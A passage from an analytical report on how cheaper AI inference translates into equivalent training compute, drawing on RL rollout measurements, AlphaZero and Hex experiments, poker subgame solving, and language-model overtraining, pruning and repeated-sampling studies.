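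Erdil thought those factors minor. The result would fail more seriously if the trades "run out of steam". If developers have already used every known technique for shifting compute from inference to training and inference still takes most of the compute, no cheaper mix is available and x can no longer be inferred from the shares. The survey of techniques that Erdil relied on, by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, found that the usable span ran from 0.7 OOM of inference for one technique to 6 OOMs for another. Erdil also rounded the survey's rule of thumb, somewhat more than one OOM for one OOM, to exactly one. The rounding has little effect on the conclusion about budgets, because x would have to be below 0.1 or above 10 to push the two kinds of compute an order of magnitude apart. It matters more for a conversion, since a tenfold saving is worth 10× at x = 1 and 6.8× at x = 1.2.

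### Savings inside the training run

The direct route starts from the training bill. Suppose a fraction f of a run's compute goes on generation, meaning inference that the developer does in order to train, and the remaining 1 − f goes on everything else. A saving of S shrinks the generation part to f/S and leaves the rest alone, so the same training now costs 1 − f + f/S of what it did. The gain is

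1 / (1 − f + f/S)

For f = 0.5 and S = 10, the gain is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8×. For f = 0.8 and the same S, it is 3.6×. The gain never exceeds 1/(1 − f), however large S is, so with f = 0.5 it stays below 2×. This is Amdahl's law. A developer that keeps its spending constant can buy more training by the same factor as the gain.

Most generation during training happens in RL, where the model often makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at a problem before each update. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports f and S measured in the same runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an openly published model with 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and timed each stage. When they started from the base model, generation took 100 of the 151 seconds in a step, so f was 0.66. Speculative decoding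 made generation 1.77 times as fast and the whole step 1.41 times as fast, close to the 1.40 that the formula predicts. When they continued training a model that already wrote long chains of thought, f was 0.72. In a simulation of a model with 235 billion parameters, a 4.07-fold speed-up of generation gave 1.96× overall, which implies an f of about 0.65 and a maximum overall speed-up near 2.9×.

Other groups report similar shares. *NgramRL* (2026) reports that generation alone can take more than 70% of the time for an RL step, and *Beat the long tail* (2025) reports that rollouts take most of the elapsed time of RL at current scales.

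These are shares of time, and shares of arithmetic can be quite different. Training on a token takes roughly three times the arithmetic of generating it, because training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation is a quarter of the total arithmetic. Federico Cassano, research lead for Cursor's coding model Composer 2, makes this argument in the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He calls it a "myth" that RL uses far more inference FLOP than training FLOP, and blames the high generation shares on unoptimised open-source inference software. If the chips are used efficiently, generating rollouts should take only a third as many GPUs as doing the updates.

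Both sets of numbers can be right, because f falls as inference improves. If f starts at 0.8, a tenfold saving shrinks generation from 80 units to 8 while the other work stays at 20, so generation is now 29% of the total, close to Cassano's quarter. A further tenfold saving would give only 1.35×. Developers who have already optimised their inference have less left to gain this way, and the leading companies' systems are probably more optimised than the academic ones in which researchers usually measure f.

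Speculative decoding adds arithmetic, so in Iso and colleagues' runs the FLOP count of training rose even as the bill fell. The company, which pays for chip time, would see a saving of 1.41×, but an analyst who defines training compute strictly in FLOP would see none.

Some runtime savings don't carry over into RL at all. RL needs samples from the model it is updating, so a distilled model can't simply replace the larger one when the larger one is being trained. Storing numbers in fewer bits can cause a similar problem, because the rollouts then come from a slightly different model than the one being updated. Speculative decoding avoids this by leaving the distribution of the text unchanged, and Iso and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of competition problems rose along almost identical curves with and without it. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), using fast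 4-bit inference for rollouts meant running the forward pass of training in 4 bits as well, and the standard version of the format made training diverge until Cursor's engineers changed how it scales numbers. A value of S derived from prices will therefore be too high for the direct route, since distillation probably accounts for much of the measured fall in prices.

### How much of a whole training run is generation

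The conversion also has to account for RL's share of the whole run, which has changed quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until about September 2024 most language models used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Ord's figure for the first reasoning models is similar, with RL adding about 1% to pre-training compute. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with a chart that showed roughly as much compute for RL as for pre-training. That was ten times the RL compute used for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. At Cursor, 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into continued pre-training and RL on top of Moonshot's openly published Kimi K2.5. Cursor hasn't said how that 85% was split, so RL's share is lower by an unknown amount.

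Multiplying the RL share by the share of generation within RL gives an f for the whole run.

| Training run | f | Gain at S = 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL adds 1%, generation is 70% of RL | 0.007 | 1.006× | 1.007× |
| RL is half, generation is 25% of RL | 0.125 | 1.13× | 1.14× |
| RL is half, generation is 70% of RL | 0.35 | 1.46× | 1.54× |
| RL stage alone, generation is 25% | 0.25 | 1.29× | 1.33× |
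| RL stage alone, generation is 70% | 0.70 | 2.70× | 3.33× |

For a run like Grok 4's, a tenfold saving is worth between 1.1× and 1.5× on the direct route, far below the 4.6× from the exchange-rate route at x = 1.5. The middle rows depend on what xAI's chart measures. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak arithmetic speed in pre-training and 5–20% in RL, because RL is heavy on inference, though its appendix gives 1–10% for RL. If the chart shows chip time, RL's share of Grok 4's arithmetic was well under half.

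An f of 0.5 or 0.8 for a whole run looks too high on this evidence unless the model writes much more than it trains on. If the developer generates k tokens for every token it keeps, and the chips are equally busy throughout, f is k/(k + 3). Keeping one token in three gives 0.5, and one in twelve gives 0.8. Producing synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote, can easily involve discarding that many tokens.

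But training compute figures often exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. The rest went into experiments, data generation, models that the companies never released and other research. Cheaper inference reduces some of that spending without changing the training compute counted for any released model. Epoch AI raises the related question of whether a small model's total should include the training compute of a larger model whose synthetic data it learned from. Analysts haven't agreed on an answer, and the value of f depends on it.

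### Generating better data and training on it

So far the developer has used cheaper inference to do the same training for less. It could instead spend as much on generation as before and have the model think harder about the data it produces. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes how this might work. A reasoning model writes many proofs and computer programs, software checks which are correct, and the developer adds the best ones to the text used to pre-train its next model. Ord suggests that this is useful when good text is scarcer than text in general. The internet still has about 30 times as much text as GPT-4's pre-training used, but much of it is poor. Essays and other writing are harder to check, but a model could still draft many, edit them heavily and keep the best.

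Cursor does something similar in RL. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and the system created harder tasks during the run as the model began to solve most of the existing ones. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one type of task in which an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, and the model in training has to reimplement it and pass the original tests.

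Ord's more ambitious proposal repeats the process. First the developer amplifies a model by giving it a lot of extra inference compute, and trains a new model to produce the amplified model's answers without the extra compute. The developer then amplifies the new model, trains another on those answers, and so on. Other researchers had already described the idea, usually calling it iterated distillation and amplification.

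DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. It began with an untrained neural network that took a board position and returned promising moves and a prediction of the winner. Before each move, a search procedure called the network thousands of times to look ahead, and the two together played much better than the network alone. After this combined player had played 25,000 games against itself, the software trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and who had won. Then it began another round, running the search with the improved network. Within 36 hours the program had overtaken the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds by Ord's calculation.

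In a loop like this, nearly all the compute is inference. If the search calls the network 1,000 times for each move and the software trains once on the result, f is 1,000/1,003, and a tenfold saving cuts the compute for the whole process by a factor of about 9.7. The direct route then gives almost the full S without an exchange rate. The saved compute can also go toward deeper search in each round, which should give the network better moves to learn from.

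Training captured only part of the benefit of search, though. The final AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating, the usual measure of strength in such games, of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. So training had turned a great deal of inference into a network that played at a professional level without search, but searching during play still added more than 2,000 points.

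Nobody has shown that the loop works as well for language models. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on the output of many runs of its earlier reasoning model o1, but wrote in October 2025 that the absence of a clear success by any lab "should give pause". Composer 2.5's training includes a similar but more limited method. When the model makes a particular mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the software inserts a hint into the text at that point, records how the hint changes the model's next words, and trains the model to respond that way without the hint. The improvement comes from a better prompt rather than longer thinking, and the method corrects single errors rather than raising the model's general ability.

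Ord lists several ways the loop could fall short. It might plateau quickly, need a larger model at each round, take too many rounds or too long over each, or require years of engineering. A runtime saving mainly reduces the time and cost of each round. If a language model stopped learning from its own amplified answers after five rounds, a tenfold saving would get the developer to the same plateau sooner, but it would not be equivalent to a large increase in training compute by this route.

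## Exchange rates measured in board games

Using an exchange rate to convert a runtime saving into training compute requires a measured value of x, and the cleanest measurement comes from a board game. Game-playing programs suit this work because researchers can set their inference compute exactly and test them in millions of quick games. Some games also have a program that plays perfectly, which sets a fixed upper limit on the scale of playing strength.

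### Looking ahead with a trained network

AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general version of AlphaGo Zero, learned chess and shogi as well as Go. It uses its training compute for the same cycle of self-play, search and training.

In a real game, the program uses inference compute on tree search. The search follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't seen, runs the network once to estimate who will win from there, and passes the estimate back along the line. Each new position is a node in the tree. At every position s along the way, the search picks the move a with the highest value of

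Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, N(s) and N(s,a) count the visits to the position and to the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but that have had few visits. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the example of a move that wins a pawn. If the search finds a dangerous reply, Q falls, and later visits go to a safer move. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

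Each node takes about one run of the network, so inference compute per move is roughly the number of nodes multiplied by the compute per run. A researcher can double inference compute by doubling the number of nodes, without retraining the network.

Elo ratings measure the result. If player i has rating r_i and player j has rating r_j, the expected score of i, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

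A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points higher should score about 91%. These predictions depend only on rating differences, so ratings from different studies can't be compared unless the studies share a reference player.

### Jones's Hex experiment

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Bigger boards make the game harder. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons and training runs of varying length. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the agents during training and had each pair play 1,024 games, half with each agent as black, for a total of about 700 million games. Jones set the top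 of the Elo scale at zero, the rating of MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any agent reached at each level of training compute. The rating stays at the level of random play at first, then rises by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute until it levels off at perfect play. On the 9×9 board, random play is about 2,000 Elo below perfect play, so the climb takes about four orders of magnitude of compute. Each step up in board size raises the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

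All these agents searched 64 nodes per move, both in training and in the rating games. Jones then took agents trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search in the rating games from 1 to 512 nodes. An agent's rating rises with more search, steeply at first and then more slowly. By combining results across agents, Jones found the smallest combinations of training and inference compute that reached a given Elo. On logarithmic axes, the combinations for each Elo form a nearly straight line. Each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same Elo by a factor of about fifteen, until the search is down to one node.

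In the notation used here, one OOM of training replaces log₁₀ 15 OOMs of inference, so

x = log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18

A fifteenfold runtime saving, used for deeper search, would be equivalent to ten times the training compute. Jones reports the factor as "about" fifteen, without an error range. A factor of 12 would make x 1.08, and a factor of 18 would make it 1.26. Jones's result is also one of the two sources for Forethought's rough range of 1 to 2 for x.

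Dividing the 500-Elo slope by the gain from a tenfold deeper search would probably overestimate x, because the slope holds the number of nodes fixed, not the compute. Agents with more training compute probably had bigger networks, at least on the harder boards, so their 64 nodes took more arithmetic. Part of the 500 Elo would then come from extra inference compute. Language model charts that count tokens instead of operations cause the same confusion.

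### Why the two budgets trade at all

Jones had expected inference compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to produce a network that plays well in every position.

Training uses billions of times more compute than searching for a single move. Jones found that a network with 500,000 parameters could play perfectly on the 9×9 board, and running it once takes about 500,000 operations. A 64-node search therefore takes about 32 million operations, while the largest 9×9 training runs used about 10¹⁷. Suppose a developer raises training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations and cuts the search by a factor of fifteen. The extra training takes 9 × 10¹⁶ operations and saves about 3 × 10⁷ on each move, so it reduces total compute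 only after roughly three billion moves. An exchange rate near 1 means that multiplying training compute by some factor allows search compute to be divided by about the same factor, even though the absolute amounts differ by a factor of billions.

Jones noted that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a toy game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Jones suggested that a Hex agent might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the agent with the better best strategy wins. Jones called the match serendipity, and it isn't exact. A slope of 500 Elo per OOM implies that the agent with twice the compute wins 70% of games, not 67%. When Jones rated every agent by its games against one strong opponent, the fitted slope was 600, which implies 74%.

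The toy game fits results from other games less well. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row on a board with rotating quadrants. They show that if each tenfold increase in compute adds a constant number of Elo points, the odds of winning grow as a power of compute, with an exponent equal to that number divided by 400. The exponent is 1 in the toy game, about 1.3 in Jones's Hex results, and 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, where a tenfold increase adds 220 Elo. With an exponent of 0.55, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins only 59% of games.

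They don't know why Hex is so different. Jones varied both the depth and width of the networks, while they varied only the width, and the games themselves may matter. The exchange rate x depends on how much a tenfold increase in training compute helps compared with a tenfold increase in search. The benefit from training compute is less than half as large in Connect Four as in Hex, so x isn't 1.18 in Connect Four unless the benefit from search falls in the same proportion.

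Jones measured the trade-off on only one board size of one game, with networks that were tiny by modern standards. Reproductions of AlphaZero for Go have used networks that need about 2 billion operations per run, 4,000 times as many as Jones's 500,000-parameter network. GPT-3's training took about three million times as much compute as the largest Hex run. Jones showed that results on small boards predicted results on larger ones, but tested this only for the training curves, not for the trade-off with search. Jones also used a modified search algorithm that needs far fewer nodes than the standard one, so the figure of fifteen could easily be different for a less efficient search.

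### Where the trade stops

In their survey, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that tree search can trade up to 1.6 OOMs of training compute for 1.6 OOMs of inference compute, a factor of about 40 on each side. The average rate is 1 OOM per OOM, close to Jones's figure. But according to the survey's summary table, which Epoch AI reprints, the range "suddenly approaches 0" as a model approaches perfect performance.

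On Jones's scale, perfect play is 0 Elo, so a network that plays at −1,000 without search can gain at most 1,000 from searching. A network at −20 can gain at most 20, whether from more search or more training. Once a program plays perfectly, an inference saving has no training equivalent, because neither more search nor more training can improve its play. The formula S^(1/x) still produces a number, though. With x = 1.18, it equates a hundredfold saving with 50 times the training compute.

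Ratings reach a ceiling abruptly in other games too. For Connect Four, Neumann and Gros compared their agents with a solver that always plays optimally. Ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of network size until the agents were within about 10 Elo of the solver, then stopped rising.

In a test at fixed inference compute, fully trained Connect Four agents of different sizes played each other with the same number of operations per move, so a network that took ten times as many operations to run got a tenth of the search steps. Bigger networks still played better up to a certain size, which rose with the compute budget. Beyond that size, networks had too few search steps left for the trend to continue. A developer who moves compute from inference into a bigger network will therefore reach a size at which the trade stops improving play, even if the game is far from solved.

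The trade can also fail because training stops helping. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that agents for checkers and Oware, an African game of sowing seeds, got better as their networks grew and then abruptly got worse. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, because agents trained with other settings achieved higher ratings. The paper attributes the reversal to the structure of these games, in which many lines of play converge on a small set of endings, making endgame positions unusually common in the training data. The larger networks got better at predicting these positions but worse at the early positions that decide games. Where a larger network plays worse, the extra training compute replaces no search, and x has no sensible value.

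### Go and chess with and without search

The best-known evidence for the value of search is the gap of more than 2,000 Elo between AlphaGo Zero and its network alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports this gap from a single tournament with five seconds per move, in which the network alone played its most probable move. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

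These two points can't give an exchange rate, because they are too few to trace a curve and training compute is the same in both. They do allow a rough estimate of how much search improved play. An earlier, smaller version of the network ran 1,600 steps of search in about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, five seconds would allow 20,000 steps, though the larger network was presumably slower. Search therefore used roughly four OOMs more inference compute than a single run of the network, and added around 500 Elo per OOM.

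The same tournament also allows a crude comparison in the other direction. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, scored 3,144 Elo while running its search on 176 GPUs. AlphaGo Zero's network came within 90 points of that without searching at all. But much of the network's improvement came from a better design, which Silver and colleagues found was worth about 1,200 Elo in two steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate a trade of training compute for search compute.

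Braun's chess program gives a fuller curve. Its 6.3-million-parameter network took 2.5 days to train on eight consumer GPUs. Braun played the finished network against Stockfish 13, a strong chess program, at five levels of search:

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

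The average gain over the last three steps is 265 Elo per OOM, but the first of them is worth more than three times the last. If a tenfold increase in training compute were always worth the same number of Elo points, x would more than triple over this range. It may not be, because the ratings levelled off when Braun kept training the network, and Braun expects further training of the same kind to add only tens of points. The gains from training and from search were both shrinking, and since nobody varied the two budgets together, the ratio between the gains is unknown. Some of the decline in the gain from search may come from the deeper searches examining up to 16 positions at once to keep the GPU busy, which can make each search step less useful.

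Braun's experiments with smaller networks show a problem with measuring compute in operations. One distilled network had 13 times fewer parameters than its teacher and matched the teacher's strength when it got 850 searches against the teacher's 64, which is about the same number of operations. But it didn't run 13 times faster on the chip. In the time the teacher took for 64 searches, the small network could complete only 186, and with those it was 166 Elo weaker. Jones's x of 1.18 counts operations, so an exchange rate in dollars could differ noticeably from it.

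### Poker and the figure of 100,000

The largest claims for search come from poker. Noam Brown, who built poker programs before working on reasoning models at OpenAI, has told audiences that letting a poker program search for about 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger. The published measurements behind this comparison show a smaller effect.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) gives exchange rates for poker. It covers techniques used in Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The full game has 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve. The usual approach was to solve a simplified version in advance, grouping similar hands into "buckets" that the program treats as identical, to produce a strategy called the blueprint. During play, the program can also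 compute a finer strategy for the part of the game it has reached, which is called subgame solving. This is harder than search in Go because the best play in one part of a poker game depends on what the opponent could have won in other parts.

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to a perfect counter-strategy than an optimal strategy would. The unit is a thousandth of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, and lower is better. They used three smaller versions of hold'em:

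| Game | Smallest blueprint | Smallest, with solving | Largest blueprint | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 150× |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 49.1 | 41.4 | 150× |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 113.3 | 345.5 | 100× |

The solving column shows the best of the solving methods tested. In the two flop games, solving during play performs slightly worse than a blueprint with 150 times as many buckets. In turn hold'em, it performs much better than a blueprint with 100 times as many, the largest increase measured for that game.

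The 100,000 figure may come from extrapolating the turn game's results. Over the game's two OOMs of buckets, each tenfold increase cut exploitability by about 29% on average. If that trend continued for three more OOMs, a blueprint 100,000 times the size of the smallest would have an exploitability of about 124, close to the 113 that the smallest achieves with solving. But the trend is unlikely to continue that far, because such a blueprint would need 20 million buckets and the turn game has only 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets. With a bucket for every situation, there would be no error from grouping hands, so exploitability would have to fall much faster than the trend at some stage before that point. The true equivalent is therefore probably below 100,000.

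*RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), the slides of a Stanford lecture, presents the poker result as a scaling chart and cites the 2017 paper for it. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the notes to a podcast interview with Brown, instead equates one unit of inference compute with a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. These figures vary by a factor of 100 between accounts, so they can't support a conversion, and in any case the number of buckets measures size, not training compute.

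More inference compute didn't always help, either. One simple kind of subgame solving assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. It worked well on large flop hold'em with the two smaller blueprints, but with the largest it raised exploitability to 397, compared with 41 without subgame solving.

Even if the figure of 100,000 were right, it wouldn't show that inference compute is worth more than training compute. Without solving, the program only looks up its move in a stored table. If that lookup takes, say, a microsecond, then solving for 20 seconds multiplies inference time by 20 million, or 7.3 OOMs, to gain the equivalent of 5 OOMs of model size. If we treat model size as a proxy for training compute, x is about 1.5, a worse rate for inference than Jones measured in Hex.

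## Exchange rates from sampling, pruning and overtraining in language models

Developers of language models can exchange training compute for inference compute. The simplest way to use more inference is repeated sampling, or having the model answer the same question many times and keeping one answer. Pruning, which deletes parameters from a trained model, and overtraining, which trains a small model on extra text, instead use more training compute to reduce the compute needed to run the model.

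Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson's 2023 survey for Epoch AI was the first to put these techniques on a common scale. Erdil later used it to reason about budgets.

### The 2023 survey

For each technique, Villalobos and Atkinson drew equal-performance curves on logarithmic axes of training and inference compute. The curves bend, and at either end a large increase in one kind of compute saves little of the other. They counted only the part of each curve where, at the margin, saving one OOM of either kind of compute takes less than 6 OOMs of the other. This means the exchange rate x, in the notation used here, lies between 1/6 and 6. The cut-off is a convention, and a stricter one would shorten every measured span.

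Epoch AI reprints the results. These are the rows for language models, with the average x worked out from the two spans:

| Technique | Span in training compute | Span in inference compute | Average x | Usual practice in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | 0.6 | Minimal training compute |
| Pruning | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | about 1 | Minimal training compute |
| Sampling, costly checking | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | 1.45 | Minimal inference compute |
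| Sampling, cheap checking | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | 2 | Minimal inference compute |

Chains of thought have no span in the table, because at the time a model either wrote one or didn't. Cheap checking means software can easily test an answer, such as a formal proof or a program that has to pass automatic tests. On such tasks a developer can usefully sample up to a million times as many answers. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to qualify, and mentioned hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. The cheap-checking row matches the pessimistic end of Forethought's range, an x of 2.

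Their rule of thumb is that each technique can save about 1 OOM of either training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other. Because x is the change in inference compute divided by the change in training compute, both in OOMs, it is above 1 when a developer adds inference to save training and below 1 when a developer does the reverse. Sampling more answers adds 1.45 OOMs of inference to save 1 OOM of training, so x is 1.45. Overtraining adds 1.2 OOMs of training to save 0.7 OOM of inference, or 1.7 for each OOM saved, so x is about 0.6.

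Each technique worked in only one direction, for the reason given in the last column of the table. Developers in 2023 mostly trained with as little compute as the target performance allowed and drew a single answer, so they could add training through overtraining or add inference through sampling, but could not reduce either. At any point on a smooth curve, x is the same whichever way the developer moves. The averages differ because the curve bends and because overtraining and sampling follow different curves.

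Combining techniques usually saves less than the sum of their separate savings. Villalobos and Atkinson did find cases where the savings added up fully, and they expected overtraining and tree search to combine well because the two work differently. Overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of parameters, so a developer who has done one gains less from the other. Overall, Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, except on tasks where solutions are easy to check, where the savings might be 6 orders of magnitude or more.

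### Why the first part of overtraining is nearly free

The overtraining row follows from the scaling law for training loss that Ho and colleagues also used. Call its A/N^α term a, the loss that comes from having only N parameters, and its B/D^β term b, the loss that comes from having only D tokens of training data. Suppose a developer makes the model p% smaller, where p is small, and adds q% more data to keep the loss the same. Shrinking the model raises the loss in proportion to αa × p, and the data lowers it in proportion to βb × q, so q has to equal p × αa/(βb). Inference compute per token falls by p%. Training compute is about 6ND, so it rises by (q − p)%. The exchange rate is therefore

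x = p/(q − p) = βb/(αa − βb)

For the recipe that minimises training compute, αa equals βb and x is infinite, so the first slight reduction in model size requires no extra training compute. As the model shrinks further, a grows, b falls and x drops. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which produced the standard rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, gives exponents of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these, the developer can cut inference compute by 0.41 OOM with 0.17 OOM of extra training compute before x falls to 1. Between x = 6 and x = 1/6, training compute rises by 1.2 OOMs and inference compute falls by 0.7, matching the survey's figures. The average x over this range is 0.6, but x itself changes by a factor of 36.

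A developer who overtrains moderately gets a much better rate than the average. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated which model needs the least total compute for a given quality and expected amount of use. To match the quality of a standard 30-billion-parameter model and process 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data. This reduces total compute by 28%. Training compute rises by a factor of 1.29 and inference compute falls by more than half, so x averages about 3.1 over this change.

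The far end of the span is less certain, because the model there sees some 400 times as many tokens per parameter as at the start, well beyond the range of the original Chinchilla experiments. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling even at the highest ratio, which they tested on only one model size, but it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios would predict. Their fit to all the runs gives α = 0.18 and β = 0.24. With these values, the span calculated above widens to 1.6 OOMs of training for 0.95 OOM of inference, and the average x is still 0.6. However, none of their fitted curves matched the longest runs of the smallest model.

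### What pruning saves

Pruning a model is quick, but it does damage. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, pruned ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters and found that the remaining score follows a power law,

score after pruning = original score × P₀ × (1 − r)^c

where r is the share of parameters removed and P₀ and c are fitted constants. For multiple-choice tests of common sense and simple reasoning, c is about 0.22 and P₀ about 0.95, so a model that loses half its parameters keeps about 82% of its score. For question answering, c is 2.42 and P₀ is 1.45, and the same model would keep only 27%. Performance collapsed for every model once pruning went beyond 70–80%.

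If pruning lowers a model's score, the developer has to train the model further to return it to the original's equal-performance curve. *P² Law* (2024) counts the compute for this extra training as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters left after pruning and D is the number of additional tokens. It notes that continued pre-training on a large dataset restores performance more fully than fine-tuning on a small one, but needs much more hardware. A pruned model's full training compute therefore includes the training of the original large model as well as the recovery training.

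Pruning can save much less running time than the share of parameters removed. Deleting the least important individual weights harms accuracy least, but Sengupta and colleagues measured a speed-up of only about 1.2×, because ordinary hardware gains little from scattered zeros in a model's matrices. Narrowing the layers gave about 1.4×. Removing whole layers gave more than 5× at 90% pruning, but by then the model was no longer useful. These results suggest that pruning won't reduce running time by the full order of magnitude given for inference in the survey's pruning row.

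Their results also support the claim that pruning and overtraining overlap. LLaMA-13B and OPT-30B kept competitive scores until they had lost 30–40% of their parameters. Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini, small recent models that score well for their size, got sharply worse before losing 20%, probably because they had fewer spare parameters.

### Drawing many answers

When a language model writes, it normally picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so repeated attempts at a question produce different answers. If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

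pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 50% with 14 attempts and 90% with 45. The benchmark score is the average of this probability, called pass@k for k attempts, over all problems. Inference compute rises about k-fold, and training compute doesn't change.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated sampling helps, drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem on tests of mathematics and programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an openly published DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system then available solved 43% with one attempt.

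When they plotted the score against the logarithm of the number of attempts, models from the same family traced curves of the same shape, shifted sideways. This suggests that the exchange rate between two such models is roughly the same at any score. If a small model needs 20 times as many attempts as a larger one to reach a low score, it also needs roughly 20 times as many to reach a high score.

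The rate depends on the task and on whether one counts compute or attempts. Brown and colleagues compared two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For any fixed amount of inference compute, the small model solved more problems on three of the four tests, since it could make many more attempts. Sardana and colleagues report that Meta trained the Llama 3 family on 15 trillion tokens, so the larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. On those three tests, the additional training compute saved no inference compute, so x was effectively zero or below. On the fourth, a set of competitive programming problems, the large model almost always needed less inference compute to reach a given score.

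These comparisons assume that someone can recognise the correct answer. Software tests can do that for most programming tasks, but a mathematics question with no answer key needs another method. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer and choosing by a separate model's scores. The small Llama model produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, with 100 attempts per problem, and for 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best score from choosing a single answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A hundredfold runtime saving used for more attempts would therefore add less than one percentage point, which corresponds to little training compute.

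On MATH, pass@k can also reward guessing because the checker looks only at the final answer. The pass rate of a 160-million-parameter model rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues read a sample of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's correct answers to easier school problems and found that more than 90% used valid reasoning. That check doesn't cover a model fifty times smaller.

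Theoretical work also finds that the benefit of sampling depends on the checker. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a simplified mathematical model that can be solved exactly. In this model, drawing more candidates beats training on more data when the checker that picks among them is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

### Snell and colleagues' comparison with a larger model

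Before reasoning models were widely available, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) directly compared extra inference with using a larger model in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH questions. Most of Villalobos and Atkinson's evidence on language models had come from settings where the correct answer was known, and Snell and colleagues wanted to study settings where it wasn't. They trained one version of the model to revise its own answers and another to score each step of a solution, so that they could search for promising solutions. They also sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts.

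The best way to use inference compute depended on question difficulty. Easy questions benefited most from repeated revision, and harder ones from a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the best method for each difficulty level matched the performance of drawing many answers while using up to four times less inference compute. This changes the exchange rate, because the same amount of inference compute can replace more training.

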